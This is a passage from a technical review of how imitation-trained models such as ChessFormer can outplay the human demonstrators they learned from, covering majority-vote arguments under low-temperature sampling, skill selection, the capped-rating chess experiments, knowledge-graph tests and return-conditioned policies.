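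The same reasoning gives the limit of 1 − t on greedy play in the trap example. It also gives a more exact version of the condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that the demonstrators' errors be uncorrelated. Greedy play works where no single mistake is more popular than the best move. It still picks the best move when 60% of the votes are spread evenly over twelve mistakes, but not when one mistake gets 55%.

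Further sharpening can't correct a wrong majority. *SIMIT* (2026) proves a similar result for models that handle images and text and train themselves by rewarding agreement with their own most common answer. Under idealized updates, the answer that was most common at the start stays the most common, whether or not it is correct. Real networks can do better, because they use the same parameters for many questions, so training on one can change the answer to another. A chess network also shares parameters across positions, so its top move in a trap need not match the vote there, a possibility the voting proofs don't cover.

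### Specialists who play where they are strong

Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when voters differ in competence, the best rule gives more weight to the more competent ones, and that adding much weaker voters can make a simple majority less reliable. Imitation can produce such a weighting without anyone designing it, if stronger demonstrators supply more of the data in the positions they understand. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill selection, meaning that the model answers each question as the demonstrators who know that subject would.

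For two demonstrators, let w_1(s) and w_2(s) be their shares of the data in position s, which add up to 1. The learner's policy is then the average of the two demonstrators' policies, weighted by these shares, as in the earlier blend of rating groups.

Suppose player 1 scores 0.8 in openings and 0.4 in endgames, while player 2 scores 0.4 and 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, both average 0.6. If each player supplies 80% of the data in their stronger phase, a learner that samples at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.72, in both phases, so it beats both players without sharpening. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the players supply equal shares of the data in every position.

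Theorem 2.1 of the *Taxonomy* gives a condition for such a gain. Write d(s) for player 1's reward minus player 2's in position s, and E for the average over the test positions. The theorem states that transcendence requires

E[d(s)(w_1(s) − w_2(s))] > 0

The proof starts from the learner's lead over each player. The lead over player 2 is E[w_1(s) d(s)], and the lead over player 1 is −E[w_2(s) d(s)]. To beat both players, the learner needs both leads to be positive, so their sum, which is the expression in the theorem, must be positive too.

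The step does not work in reverse, since two numbers can have a positive sum when one of them is negative. Suppose that player 1 scores 0.6 everywhere, player 2 scores 0.4 everywhere, and player 1 supplies 70% of the data. The expression in the theorem is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, which is positive. But the learner scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54, which is less than player 1. The inequality is therefore necessary for transcendence but not sufficient. Because the weights add up to 1, the two original comparisons can be combined into an exact condition:

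E[w_1(s) d(s)] > max(0, E[d(s)])

The condition holds with the two specialists, where the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0, but fails with the uniformly better player, where the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.20.

In the specialists' example, if player 1's own games consist of 80% openings and 20% endgames, player 1 averages 0.72 in them, the same as the learner's score. The learner is no better than the specialists on the mix of positions they usually play, and beats them only because the test uses a different mix. Chess players can often steer towards positions they know, although their opponents also influence which positions arise, so skill selection at temperature 1 should help less in whole games than on a fixed set of test positions.

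### Five mechanisms and four grades

Voting and specialization are two ways an imitator could outperform its demonstrators. Cunningham (2023) lists five in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, using a model in which people and computers estimate numerical answers to questions.

The first is noise. People's answers vary, and averaging removes much of the variation. The second is specialization, which works as in the *Taxonomy* and depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Cunningham notes that it can also backfire, because a model asked about astrology will answer like an astrologer.

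Interpolation combines facts that different people know. Suppose Anna and Ben both know that x + y + z = 10. Anna also knows that x − y + z = 4, so she can work out that y is 3. Ben also knows that x + y − z = 6, so he can work out that z is 2. A model trained on both people's answers can infer that x is 5, and can then answer questions about all three numbers that neither Anna nor Ben could. The *Taxonomy* calls this skill generalization. In chess, it might mean combining one player's understanding of an attack with another's understanding of the endgame it leads to.

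The fourth mechanism is a better prior, meaning better assumptions about how to extend a pattern beyond the data. Cunningham gives the hypothetical example of a language model that learns to predict astronomical records and, in doing so, learns a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The cycle might appear in its output only when it is asked to continue the records, because a direct question would prompt it to answer as an astronomer would.

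The last is tacit knowledge. People can often recognize a good picture or a persuasive text without being able to produce one. A model that has learned their judgements can be used to search for something they would rate highly. This requires search as well as imitation, and the Maia networks and ChessFormer play without search.

Cunningham also distinguishes four grades of "superhuman". For each grade, the model's error must not exceed a different measure of human error. Let t be the true answer, h_i person i's answer and n the number of people. The last column uses an example with two questions, each with a true answer of 10. One person answers 8 and 16, and another answers 14 and 9.

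| Grade | Human error to match or beat | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of people's errors | (1/n) Σ E[(t − h_i)²] | 14.25 |
| Medium | The error of people's average answer | E[(t − (1/n) Σ h_i)²] | 3.63 |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | min E[(t − h_i)²] | 8.5 |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | E[min (t − h_i)²] | 2.5 |

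The medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one here, but other answers could reverse the order. Cunningham argues that noise reduction and specialization can achieve the first three grades, while the super-strong grade needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

Transcendence is the strong grade, with reward in place of squared error and a strict inequality. It occurs in Propositions 3 and 4, and in the specialists' example at temperature 1. In all three cases, the model plays only moves that at least one demonstrator sometimes plays, so none of its moves is beyond them. In Proposition 4, some specialist already plays perfectly in each position, so greedy play only equals the best player in that position. In Proposition 3, greedy play does better than the demonstrator's average in every position, but by always playing a move that the demonstrator sometimes plays.

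Averaging numerical answers can produce a better answer than anyone gave. If the truth is 10 and two people answer 9 and 12, their average of 10.5 is closer than either. Chess moves can't be averaged, so a vote can only pick a move that someone proposed. Even so, a game may be beyond any single 1000-rated player even if each of its moves is one that some 1000-rated player would find.

### Where chess departs from the model

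The proofs assume that the demonstrators cover every position, but most middlegame positions in ChessFormer's data occur only once, so there is no vote to count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that the network overcomes it by representing positions with similar prospects in similar ways. That is plausible, but the proofs can't establish whether the network's top move in a new position is the one that would have won the vote.

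The proofs also assume unlimited data, which matters more when the vote is closer. In the ordinary positions of the trap example, the best move leads each rival by 35 points, and about 30 recorded moves would almost always identify it. If two moves split the players 55 to 45, it takes roughly 270 records for the more popular one to lead with 95% probability. For a 51 to 49 split, it takes about 6,800. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove the general rule that when demonstrators are imperfect, matching their performance to within ε can require on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. A learner that may give two answers needs only about 1/ε, because it can include both candidates, but a chess player has to choose one.

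With limited data, it may also be a mistake to fit probabilities at all. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have many correct answers. A demonstrator may choose among these in a complicated way unrelated to correctness, and a learner that fits the demonstrator's probabilities has to learn those habits too. They proved that such a learner can fail on new questions even when the rule for correctness is simple, and constructed another method that succeeds. Many chess positions likewise have several good moves, and a network learns little about how to win from the players' preferences among them.

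A learner can also benefit from fitting its demonstrators imperfectly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a large network trained only on a smaller one's predictions becomes more accurate than its teacher. It learns the simpler components of the teacher's predictions, up to the complexity of the true answer, and hardly learns the rest, which includes some of the teacher's errors. A chess network might similarly learn good moves that follow a pattern more readily than haphazard blunders. It could then beat its demonstrators even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 rules this out only for a learner that copies their average exactly.

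The third assumption is that each move earns its own reward, whereas a chess game has one result after many moves. Suppose that winning takes two correct moves in a row. Player A always finds the first and never the second, and player B does the opposite, so neither ever wins. If both supplied moves in both positions, as the model assumes, the average policy would find each move half the time and win a quarter of its games. It would outperform both players while sampling at temperature 1, because the chance of winning is the product of two probabilities, which is not linear in the policy. In real games, B would never reach the second position, so the data there would come only from A, and the sampled copy would never win either.

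*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a related effect of pooling data from several policies. The pooled policy weights the demonstrators differently in each position, and the positions it reaches from a given position are not the average of those each demonstrator would have reached. A network given only the current board can begin one player's plan and continue with another's.

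Small improvements add up over a game. If blunders are independent, a player who blunders on 3% of moves gets through 40 moves without one about 30% of the time, and a player who blunders on 1% does so 67% of the time. But the value of a move also depends on what the player can do next. A sacrifice may win if the player finds the following five moves and lose otherwise. In the proofs, each move has one fixed value, so the sacrifice can count as the best move even for a model that would go on to lose the game.

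## The ChessFormer experiment with capped player ratings

According to the proofs, an imitation model should beat its best demonstrator only at low temperature, and only if the demonstrators make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions by training three ChessFormers, each on games by players under a different rating cap, and having each model play at several temperatures. Two of the models outplayed everyone they had learned from, and it is still not settled why the third did not.

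### Training and rating the networks

All three networks are transformers with 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The games come from Lichess's public database for January to October 2023, which holds about a billion games. Zhang and colleagues capped player ratings at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third, and named each network after its cap. They set no minimum, so ChessFormer 1500 also learned from players rated below 1000.

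The result of each game comes at the end of the text, so the network can't use it to predict the moves. The published settings specify 100,000 training steps of 125,000 characters each, which is 12.5 billion characters, or very roughly 30 million games. Training one network took 6 to 12 hours.

The networks can attempt illegal moves during a test game, and a network loses after five failed attempts to produce a legal one. ChessFormer's code builds on Chess-GPT, an earlier network of the same size trained on the same kind of text (Karvonen, 2024, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). About 99.8% of Chess-GPT's moves were legal. At that rate, some 8% of 40-move games would include an illegal attempt. A network at temperature 1 can recover by sampling a different move, but near temperature zero it will usually repeat the same illegal move five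 times and lose, so the rule doesn't unfairly help low temperatures. At temperatures above 1, unlikely characters become more likely, so some of the losses there may come from garbled notation rather than bad chess.

Zhang and colleagues rated the networks against the engine Stockfish at levels 1, 3 and 5, with a tenth of a second per move. They first had these levels play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. From those games, the three levels received ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

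By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 43, 12 and 2 points in these three sets of games, or 57 out of 300, while a player rated 1000 should score about 5. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The method is much worse at detecting small differences, because 300 games against these opponents leave an uncertainty of roughly 55 rating points either way, not counting any error in Stockfish's own ratings.

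### Results by temperature

Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.001, which is almost greedy play, to 1.5. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of about 1500 at 0.001. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and Malach describe its rating as similar to those of the players in its data.

The comparison between temperatures is the best-controlled part of the experiment because the network, its training and its handicaps stay the same. The network plays above its demonstrators' level when it favours its most probable moves, but not when it samples from its unaltered predictions. This difference can't come from what the network learned, since that is the same at both settings.

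The comparison between networks is harder to interpret, partly because a cap sets the maximum player rating rather than the average. The original Maia paper's figures for Lichess ratings, given earlier, allow a rough estimate of the average rating under each cap if ratings follow a bell curve.

| Network | Estimated average demonstrator | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Lead over the average | Lead over the cap |
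|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 870 | about 1500 | 630 | 500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1110 | about 1500 | 390 | 200 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 1250 | about 1500 | 250 | about 0 |

These averages count each player equally, regardless of how many games they played, and people who play a lot may be stronger than the rest. Even so, ChessFormer 1500 probably played well above its average demonstrator, though it did not meet the stricter standard of outperforming the best one.

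ChessFormer 1500's failure to exceed its cap also depends on a small margin. If Stockfish's rating from the Maia games were 50 points too low, ChessFormer 1500 would be somewhat above its cap. An error of that size would hardly affect the conclusion about ChessFormer 1000, which exceeded its cap by about 500 points.

### Where greedy play helps

If averaging works mainly by removing occasional blunders, low temperature should help a great deal in a few positions and very little elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a measure they call favor. In the notation of the proofs, where r_s(f) is the average value of the moves that policy f might choose in position s, the favor of a new policy f′ over the old one is

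F(f′, f; s) = r_s(f′) − r_s(f)

The researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. At each of ChessFormer's moves, about 38 per game, they also sampled 100 moves from the same network at temperature 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every move, and defined "favor" as the chance after the move played minus the average chance after the 100 alternatives. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75 and counted how often the chosen move was among Stockfish's top choices.

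| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Gain over temperature 1 | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 points | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 37.80% | – | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |

Near-greedy play raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The change was small in most positions but large in a few, sometimes over 5 points. For example, a hypothetical policy that changed nothing in nine out of ten positions and gained 21.5 points in the tenth would have the same average, with about four such gains per game.

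In one position that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the network settles on rook to e4. In another, Black's queen can take a bishop or a rook but would then be lost on the next move, the sort of trap that could fool most weak players. At low temperature, the network takes a pawn with check instead. Zhang and colleagues picked these positions to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often the network's top move avoids a trap.

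Favor is better evidence of where low temperature helps than of how much it helps, and the 2.15 points should not be added up over a game. Favor draws on the performance difference lemma, a result in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Under the lemma, the total gain from a new policy equals the sum of its gains at each move, but only if the value of each move is what the old policy would go on to score after it. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's evaluation instead. Over 38 moves, 2.15 points each would add up to a gain of 82 points per 100 games. That is impossible, because a player rated 1450 to 1500 already scores about 36 to 43 points against Stockfish level 1, and the total can't exceed 100. Stockfish's evaluation evidently exaggerates how much a mistake matters at this level, presumably because weak opponents often give the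 advantage back.

Even so, the near-greedy network played Stockfish's top move less than 30% of the time, and a third of its moves were outside Stockfish's top five. Some of those moves were harmless, since a position can have six or more good ones. But the network lost more games than it won against Stockfish level 1, so many of its most probable moves must be mistakes.

### The explanation from diversity

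Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes more random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. On this account, players rated below 1000 mostly know what a 1500-rated player knows but apply it unreliably, so averaging their moves helps. Players near 1500 lack knowledge that 2000-rated players have, and averaging can't supply it.

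To test this, they measured how much players' choices vary in the same position, using normalized entropy:

H(s) = −Σ f(a | s) log₂ f(a | s) / log₂ M

where M is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. If players split 50%, 30% and 20% between three moves, the sum is 1.49 bits, and with 30 legal moves H is 1.49/4.91, or 0.30.

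The researchers sampled a million games under each cap and kept positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per cap. Average entropy fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They had expected this order, but it only weakly supports their explanation.

Almost all of these common positions come from the opening, the beginning of the middlegame or the endgame. If the decisive blunders happen mostly in the middlegame, the measure misses the positions where averaging should matter most.

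Entropy also rises with any disagreement, whether or not it involves mistakes. If players divide equally between four good opening moves, the entropy is 2 bits and greedy play gains nothing by picking one. In the ordinary positions of the earlier trap example, where mistakes are scattered, the entropy is 3.1 bits and greedy play gains a lot. In the traps, where most players make the same blunder, the entropy is about 1 bit and greedy play does worse than the average player. A more direct test would compare how often the most common move is the best one with how often a typical player finds the best move. Stockfish could judge the moves in the common positions that Zhang and colleagues collected.

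Better players also make fewer mistakes, so their choices should vary less. As the cap rises, entropy falls and other things that depend on skill change with it, so we can't separate their effects with only three caps. ChessFormer 1300 had less diverse data than ChessFormer 1000 but reached about the same rating.

### A ceiling shared by all three networks

All three networks finished near 1500 despite having such different demonstrators, which suggests another explanation. A rating of about 1500 may be the ceiling for a network of this size, trained this way and playing without the board position as input. ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 would then exceed their caps because those caps are below the ceiling, and ChessFormer 1500 would fail to because its cap is at the ceiling.

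The closest comparison is Chess-GPT, which Karvonen trained on 16 million Lichess games with an average player rating of 1690, well above the ratings in ChessFormer's data. It scored 64% against Stockfish level 0, which Karvonen rates at about 1300, and 69.6% in a separate set of 5,000 games. These scores imply ratings of about 1400 and 1440 for Chess-GPT. Karvonen says the training games were, on average, played at a higher level than the model could reach, and suggests this is why trying to steer the network towards stronger play helped little from the normal starting position.

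These ratings are on a different scale from the players' Lichess ratings. The figure of 1300 is the Stockfish developers' estimate, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured level 1 at 1552 on Lichess. Even if level 0 were as strong as level 1, Chess-GPT would rate only about 1650 to 1700 on the Lichess scale, no better than its average demonstrator. This is evidence of a ceiling only if Chess-GPT almost always played its most probable move, because sampling moves according to their predicted probabilities would be enough to limit an imitator to its demonstrators' average.

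Karvonen's comparison between two network sizes avoids that difficulty. An 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer network with 50 million trained on the same games for the same number of passes. The smaller network scored 46% against level 0 and the larger one 64%, a difference worth about 130 rating points. At this scale, size limits how well such networks play.

Training time matters as well. Karvonen (2024) reported in the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that the 50-million-parameter network reached 1300 within a day and 1500 after a few more days. Chess-GPT processed about 60 billion characters in total, nearly five times as many as ChessFormer's published settings imply. Under those settings, the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network, was to fall gradually over 400,000 steps. Training stopped after 100,000 steps,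 while the rate was still close to its peak. Networks usually improve as the rate falls. The ChessFormers may therefore have had more to learn from their data.

If the ChessFormers share a ceiling of 1500, it comes from the combination of a small network, limited training and the need to work out the board from the moves. Neither a small network nor the lack of a board as input sets that limit by itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much larger language model that also plays from the text of the game, at 1755 against bots on Lichess. Their own smallest network, with only 9 million parameters, reached 2054 against bots, but it receives the board and learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

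The ceiling and diversity explanations can both be partly right. Averaging may explain how ChessFormer 1000 got so far above its demonstrators, while the network's limits may have kept ChessFormer 1500 from doing the same. The explanations lead to different predictions for a larger ChessFormer 1500 that takes the board position as input. It should pass 1500 easily if the network was the limit, but gain little if its demonstrators all lack the same knowledge.

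### Clocks and tiredness

ChessFormer also has an advantage over the players it learned from that has little to do with either explanation. Human ratings reflect games that people lost on time or because they were tired or distracted. Dziwniel and Lu measured how much worse people play in time trouble. ChessFormer never runs out of time, so part of its lead over the rating cap could come from easier playing conditions.

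Playing without a clock can't be the main reason for the lead, because the same network at temperature 1 has no clock either and doesn't pass the cap. Time trouble may still contribute to the gain from low temperature. The training text mixes hurried and considered moves, and the network at temperature 1 reproduces both. If hurried mistakes are scattered, greedy play removes most of them. In that case the network partly averages over each player's good and bad moments, as with the single demonstrator of Proposition 3.

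### Learning from Stockfish

If diverse mistakes make transcendence possible, a network that learns from one strong and consistent teacher should gain much less from averaging. Ruoss and colleagues trained such networks using positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, ignoring the moves people had chosen. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their main networks learned to predict these estimates, then played the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

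| Player | Rating in their tournament | Lichess rating against bots | Lichess rating against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as teacher | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

The largest network did not surpass its teacher, Stockfish. Its tournament rating was 412 points lower, which means it would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

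Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots, below the 2713 that Stockfish earned against bots. They suggest several reasons for the network's gap of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes escape, because the network can fail to make progress when several moves all look winning. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical errors more severely. Finally, humans and bots seldom play each other, so their ratings may no longer be comparable. ChessFormer's rating also comes from games against programs, so comparing it with human ratings calls for caution, although the gap may not be as large for weak players.

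Ruoss and colleagues' result fits the idea that a consistent teacher leaves its student little to average out, but the network's own limits could explain it equally well. In one test, they varied the time Stockfish had to evaluate each move from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, and the network trained on those evaluations solved between 83% and 85% of the puzzles throughout. If better answers from the teacher make no difference, something else probably limits the network. Stockfish also searches through future moves, while the network has to approximate the outcome in a single pass.

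Some of the shortfall comes from the network's design. Ruoss and colleagues point to transformers of similar size, built by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, that outperform theirs with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes these networks, which are also called ChessFormer but are unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models. They have a token for each square of the board and learned from up to 500 million games that an earlier Leela network played against itself. Because both the data and the design differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

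A network trained to predict evaluations learns how good every move is, not just which one the teacher chose, so this is not quite behaviour cloning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's best move. With the same number of training examples, these played about 250 rating points below networks that predicted evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a single best move carries less information, and that learning from the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. ChessFormer also sees only one chosen move in most positions, and often a bad one, so it learns from much poorer data.

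They also tested the effect of repeated positions. Their standard training set contains each position once. When they restored the natural frequencies, so that common openings appeared many times, a small network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They attribute the drop to less diverse positions. Zhang and colleagues use "diversity" differently, to mean variation between players' moves in the same position. But ChessFormer trained on whole games, so its data kept the natural frequencies, and repeated openings may have used up much of its short training.

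### Varying rating and temperature together

The ChessFormer experiment shows that lowering the temperature can make a network stronger than every player it learned from. It does not test skill conditioning, because the networks have no rating input. Each cap required a new network, so Zhang and colleagues could not set the same network to play at a 1000 rating and then at 1500, and compare how much low temperature adds at each level.

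Researchers could do this with the network suggested earlier, which would have Maia-3's rating input and no players above 1500 in its training data. They could have it play at rating settings of 1000, 1300 and 1500, both greedily and at temperature 1. Its design should be capable of playing well above 1500 when trained on better data, as Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter design is. If greedy play reached about 1500 at every setting, the players' shared lack of knowledge would be the likely limit, as Zhang and colleagues believe. If its rating instead rose with the setting and passed 1500 at the highest one, the original ChessFormers were probably too limited to show how much averaging can improve play.

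The same experiment could compare two players of equal strength with different weaknesses. Suppose greedy play at a setting of 1000 and sampling at a setting of 1500 both earn a rating of 1500. The greedy player should make few random blunders but always fall into the traps that catch most 1000-rated players. The sampling player should avoid more of those traps but make more random blunders. A move-by-move analysis with Stockfish could show this difference, which their ratings would not.

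Unfamiliar starting positions would also test where ChessFormer's top move comes from when no demonstrator has faced the position. Karvonen checked 100 of Chess-GPT's games and found that every one had left the training data by the tenth turn. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, games leave the training data almost from the first move. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a 270-million-parameter network consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It was weaker than programs that search in variants such as Chess960. If ChessFormer gained as much from low temperature in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, the gain could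 not depend on having seen many players choose a move in the same position.

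## Experiments outside chess

ChessFormer was trained on real people's games, so researchers couldn't control what each player knew or which mistakes the players shared. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues controlled both factors by inventing a world and the people who write about it. This let them test denoising, skill selection and skill generalization separately.

### Simulated demonstrators in an invented world

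The experiment used a graph of facts with the same structure as one based on Wikidata, a public database, but a language model replaced every name with a fictional one. The graph has about 25,000 entities (people, countries, occupations and so on) and 54,500 facts that link them, such as Glyndorath being the sibling of Nerythra.

Each simulated demonstrator believes some of these facts and holds false versions of the others. A false version swaps one of the two entities for another of the same type, so a person's sibling may be replaced by another person but not by a country. The demonstrators write paragraphs about one entity at a time, with a sentence for each belief. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on these paragraphs and then had it complete a sentence about every true fact. Because the names are fictional, the model could only have learned about them from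 the demonstrators.

In the denoising test, all demonstrators know the same share of the facts, chosen at random for each of them. With 100 demonstrators who each know 20%, the model's accuracy passes 80% when it always gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1, accuracy stays near 20%, the level of a single demonstrator. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators have the right answer, while the false beliefs of the other 80 are scattered over many entities, so the right answer is the most common one.

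With a single demonstrator, the model has no differing answers to average, because each demonstrator's false beliefs are fixed and the same false sentence appears every time. Greedy answers therefore can't be right more than 20% of the time. Greedy play does help with the lone demonstrator in Proposition 3, who makes a new random mistake on each occasion. With ten demonstrators, at least two know a given fact about 62% of the time. When only one does, the right answer may have no more support than any of the wrong ones.

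The experiment shows that ordinary imitation training can teach a network the demonstrators' vote accurately enough for it to benefit from choosing its most likely answer. But the conditions were ideal. The training data had ten million paragraphs about 25,000 entities, or roughly 400 per entity and four from each of the 100 demonstrators, whereas most middlegame positions in ChessFormer's data occur once. Abreu and colleagues also drew the errors independently, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people's mistakes scatter in this way.

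For the selection test, they divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a separate level of knowledge, s, in each cluster. A demonstrator writes down a fact with probability

αs + (1 − α)

The parameter α sets how strongly demonstrators favor writing about what they know, from 0, where they write about everything equally, to 1, where they write in proportion to their knowledge. Abreu and colleagues tested values from 0.8 to 1, with demonstrators who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough demonstrators, the model's accuracy came close to 100%, and accuracy was higher at higher values of α.

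As a simplified example of what α does, suppose 1,000 demonstrators each know 1% of the clusters completely and nothing about the rest, so about 10 of them know any given fact. At α = 0.9, those 10 always write the fact down, and each of the other 990 writes a false version with probability 0.1. This produces about 10 true sentences and 99 false ones. If everyone wrote about everything, there would be 990 false ones.

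Here the demonstrators supply more of the data where they are better, as Theorem 2.1 requires, but a model that sampled its answers would still be right only 9% of the time. Choosing the most likely answer raises accuracy because the false versions are scattered, which leaves the true one as the most common. The near-perfect accuracy at α below 1 therefore probably comes from both selection and voting. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but this experiment doesn't test that, because they again drew each demonstrator's false beliefs separately.

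### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

Voting, even with weighted votes, can only produce an answer that somebody gave. In the denoising and selection tests, for every question the model could get right by voting, some demonstrators had written the right answer. The generalization test rules out success by voting. One demonstrator knows who the president of Crystalia is, another knows whom that person married, and the model must name the president's spouse. No demonstrator knows both facts, so the training text contains no answer to this question, right or wrong.

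Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this test, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each demonstrator knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. The training text also included 80,000 two-step sentences that a single demonstrator could have written, which taught the model the format. The table shows its accuracy on new two-step questions.

| Method | Facts from two demonstrators | Facts from one demonstrator |
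|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: pick an entity directly linked to the first | 9% | 9% |
| Shortcut: pick the most common answer for the relation | 20% | 15% |
| Standard training | 34% | 70% |
| Training with more varied phrasing | 37% | 79% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | 62% | 92% |

The model's 34% is well above the better shortcut's 20%, so it must have combined facts from different demonstrators in some cases. But it knew nearly all of the single facts, so it failed to combine them in most cases. It combined facts twice as often when both came from the same demonstrator, perhaps because its training examples had joined facts from the same part of the graph.

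Abreu and colleagues explain the gain by a preference for simple solutions. A learner could memorize every two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts and look up two in a row. If D is the number of two-step examples, F the number of single facts and κ the fixed cost of chaining two lookups, chaining is the simpler solution when

D ≥ F + κ

With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, this condition holds unless κ is above 25,500. A learner that always found the simplest solution should then answer every question correctly. The model's accuracy rose steadily as it saw more two-step examples, but 34% is far below the 100% that the idealized argument predicts.

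Accuracy nearly doubled when the model learned to name the intermediate entity before answering. For each of the two steps, some demonstrator knows the answer, so a model that writes the steps out can select known answers instead of generalizing, although no demonstrator could have given the final answer. ChessFormer and the Maia networks choose a move without first writing out a line of play. If they combine different players' knowledge, they have to do it internally, and the model in this experiment did worst when it had to work that way.

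Even the generalization test shows only that a model can combine knowledge, not that it can invent a new skill. The demonstrators' sentences included 80,000 examples of how to join two facts, so each demonstrator lacked one of the facts rather than the skill of joining them. According to the paper, its framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills.

### Noisy labellers and reading comprehension

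The knowledge-graph experiments do not show how averaging could work when no input occurs twice. Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment with such inputs, each a list of 100 random numbers. A true linear rule assigned each list to one of ten classes. Five simulated labellers used the true rule with random errors added to its coefficients. For each of 10,000 examples, one labeller picked at random chose the class, and a linear model learned from these labels. At low temperature, and when the labellers' rules differed enough, the model was more accurate than the best labeller.

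No two labellers classified the same input, so the model could not learn from a majority vote on any input. Training instead fitted one rule as closely as possible to all five labellers' answers, and that rule should be close to the average of the labellers' own rules. Averaging five independent errors reduces their typical size by a factor of √5, to about 45%. Something similar could happen in chess positions that occur only once in the data. However, the experiment makes averaging easy because the model has exactly the same form as the true rule, and no one knows whether a chess network's errors average out as well.

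Zhang and colleagues also tested existing language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures gave better answers. This result supports using low temperatures outside chess, but it doesn't show that a model surpassed its demonstrators, because the people whose writing trained these models did not take the test.

### Asking for a high score

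None of these models was given a measure of how good the answers in its training data were. In chess, a rating input provides some of that information by describing the player's strength. Other researchers instead label each recorded action with what happened afterwards.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the idea of predicting actions from outcomes to two 2019 papers, one by Schmidhuber and one by Kumar and colleagues. A popular version is Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that learns from recordings of games or other tasks. The label for each moment is the return, the total reward from then to the end. The network learns to predict the next action from the situation, the earlier actions and the return. According to *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025), a person sets a target return when the model plays, and the method doesn't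 need value functions or policy gradients, the usual tools of reinforcement learning. Paster and colleagues describe the predicted action as the one that usually came next when the desired outcome happened.

Bayes' rule shows how the request changes the policy:

p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

The model multiplies the demonstrators' probability for action a in situation s by how often that action led to return R. In the earlier example, players choose moves A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If these moves win 45%, 30% and 60% of the time, requesting a win changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.21 and 0.28. The average chance of winning rises from 43.5% to 46%. This small improvement requires no change of temperature, and A is still the most probable move.

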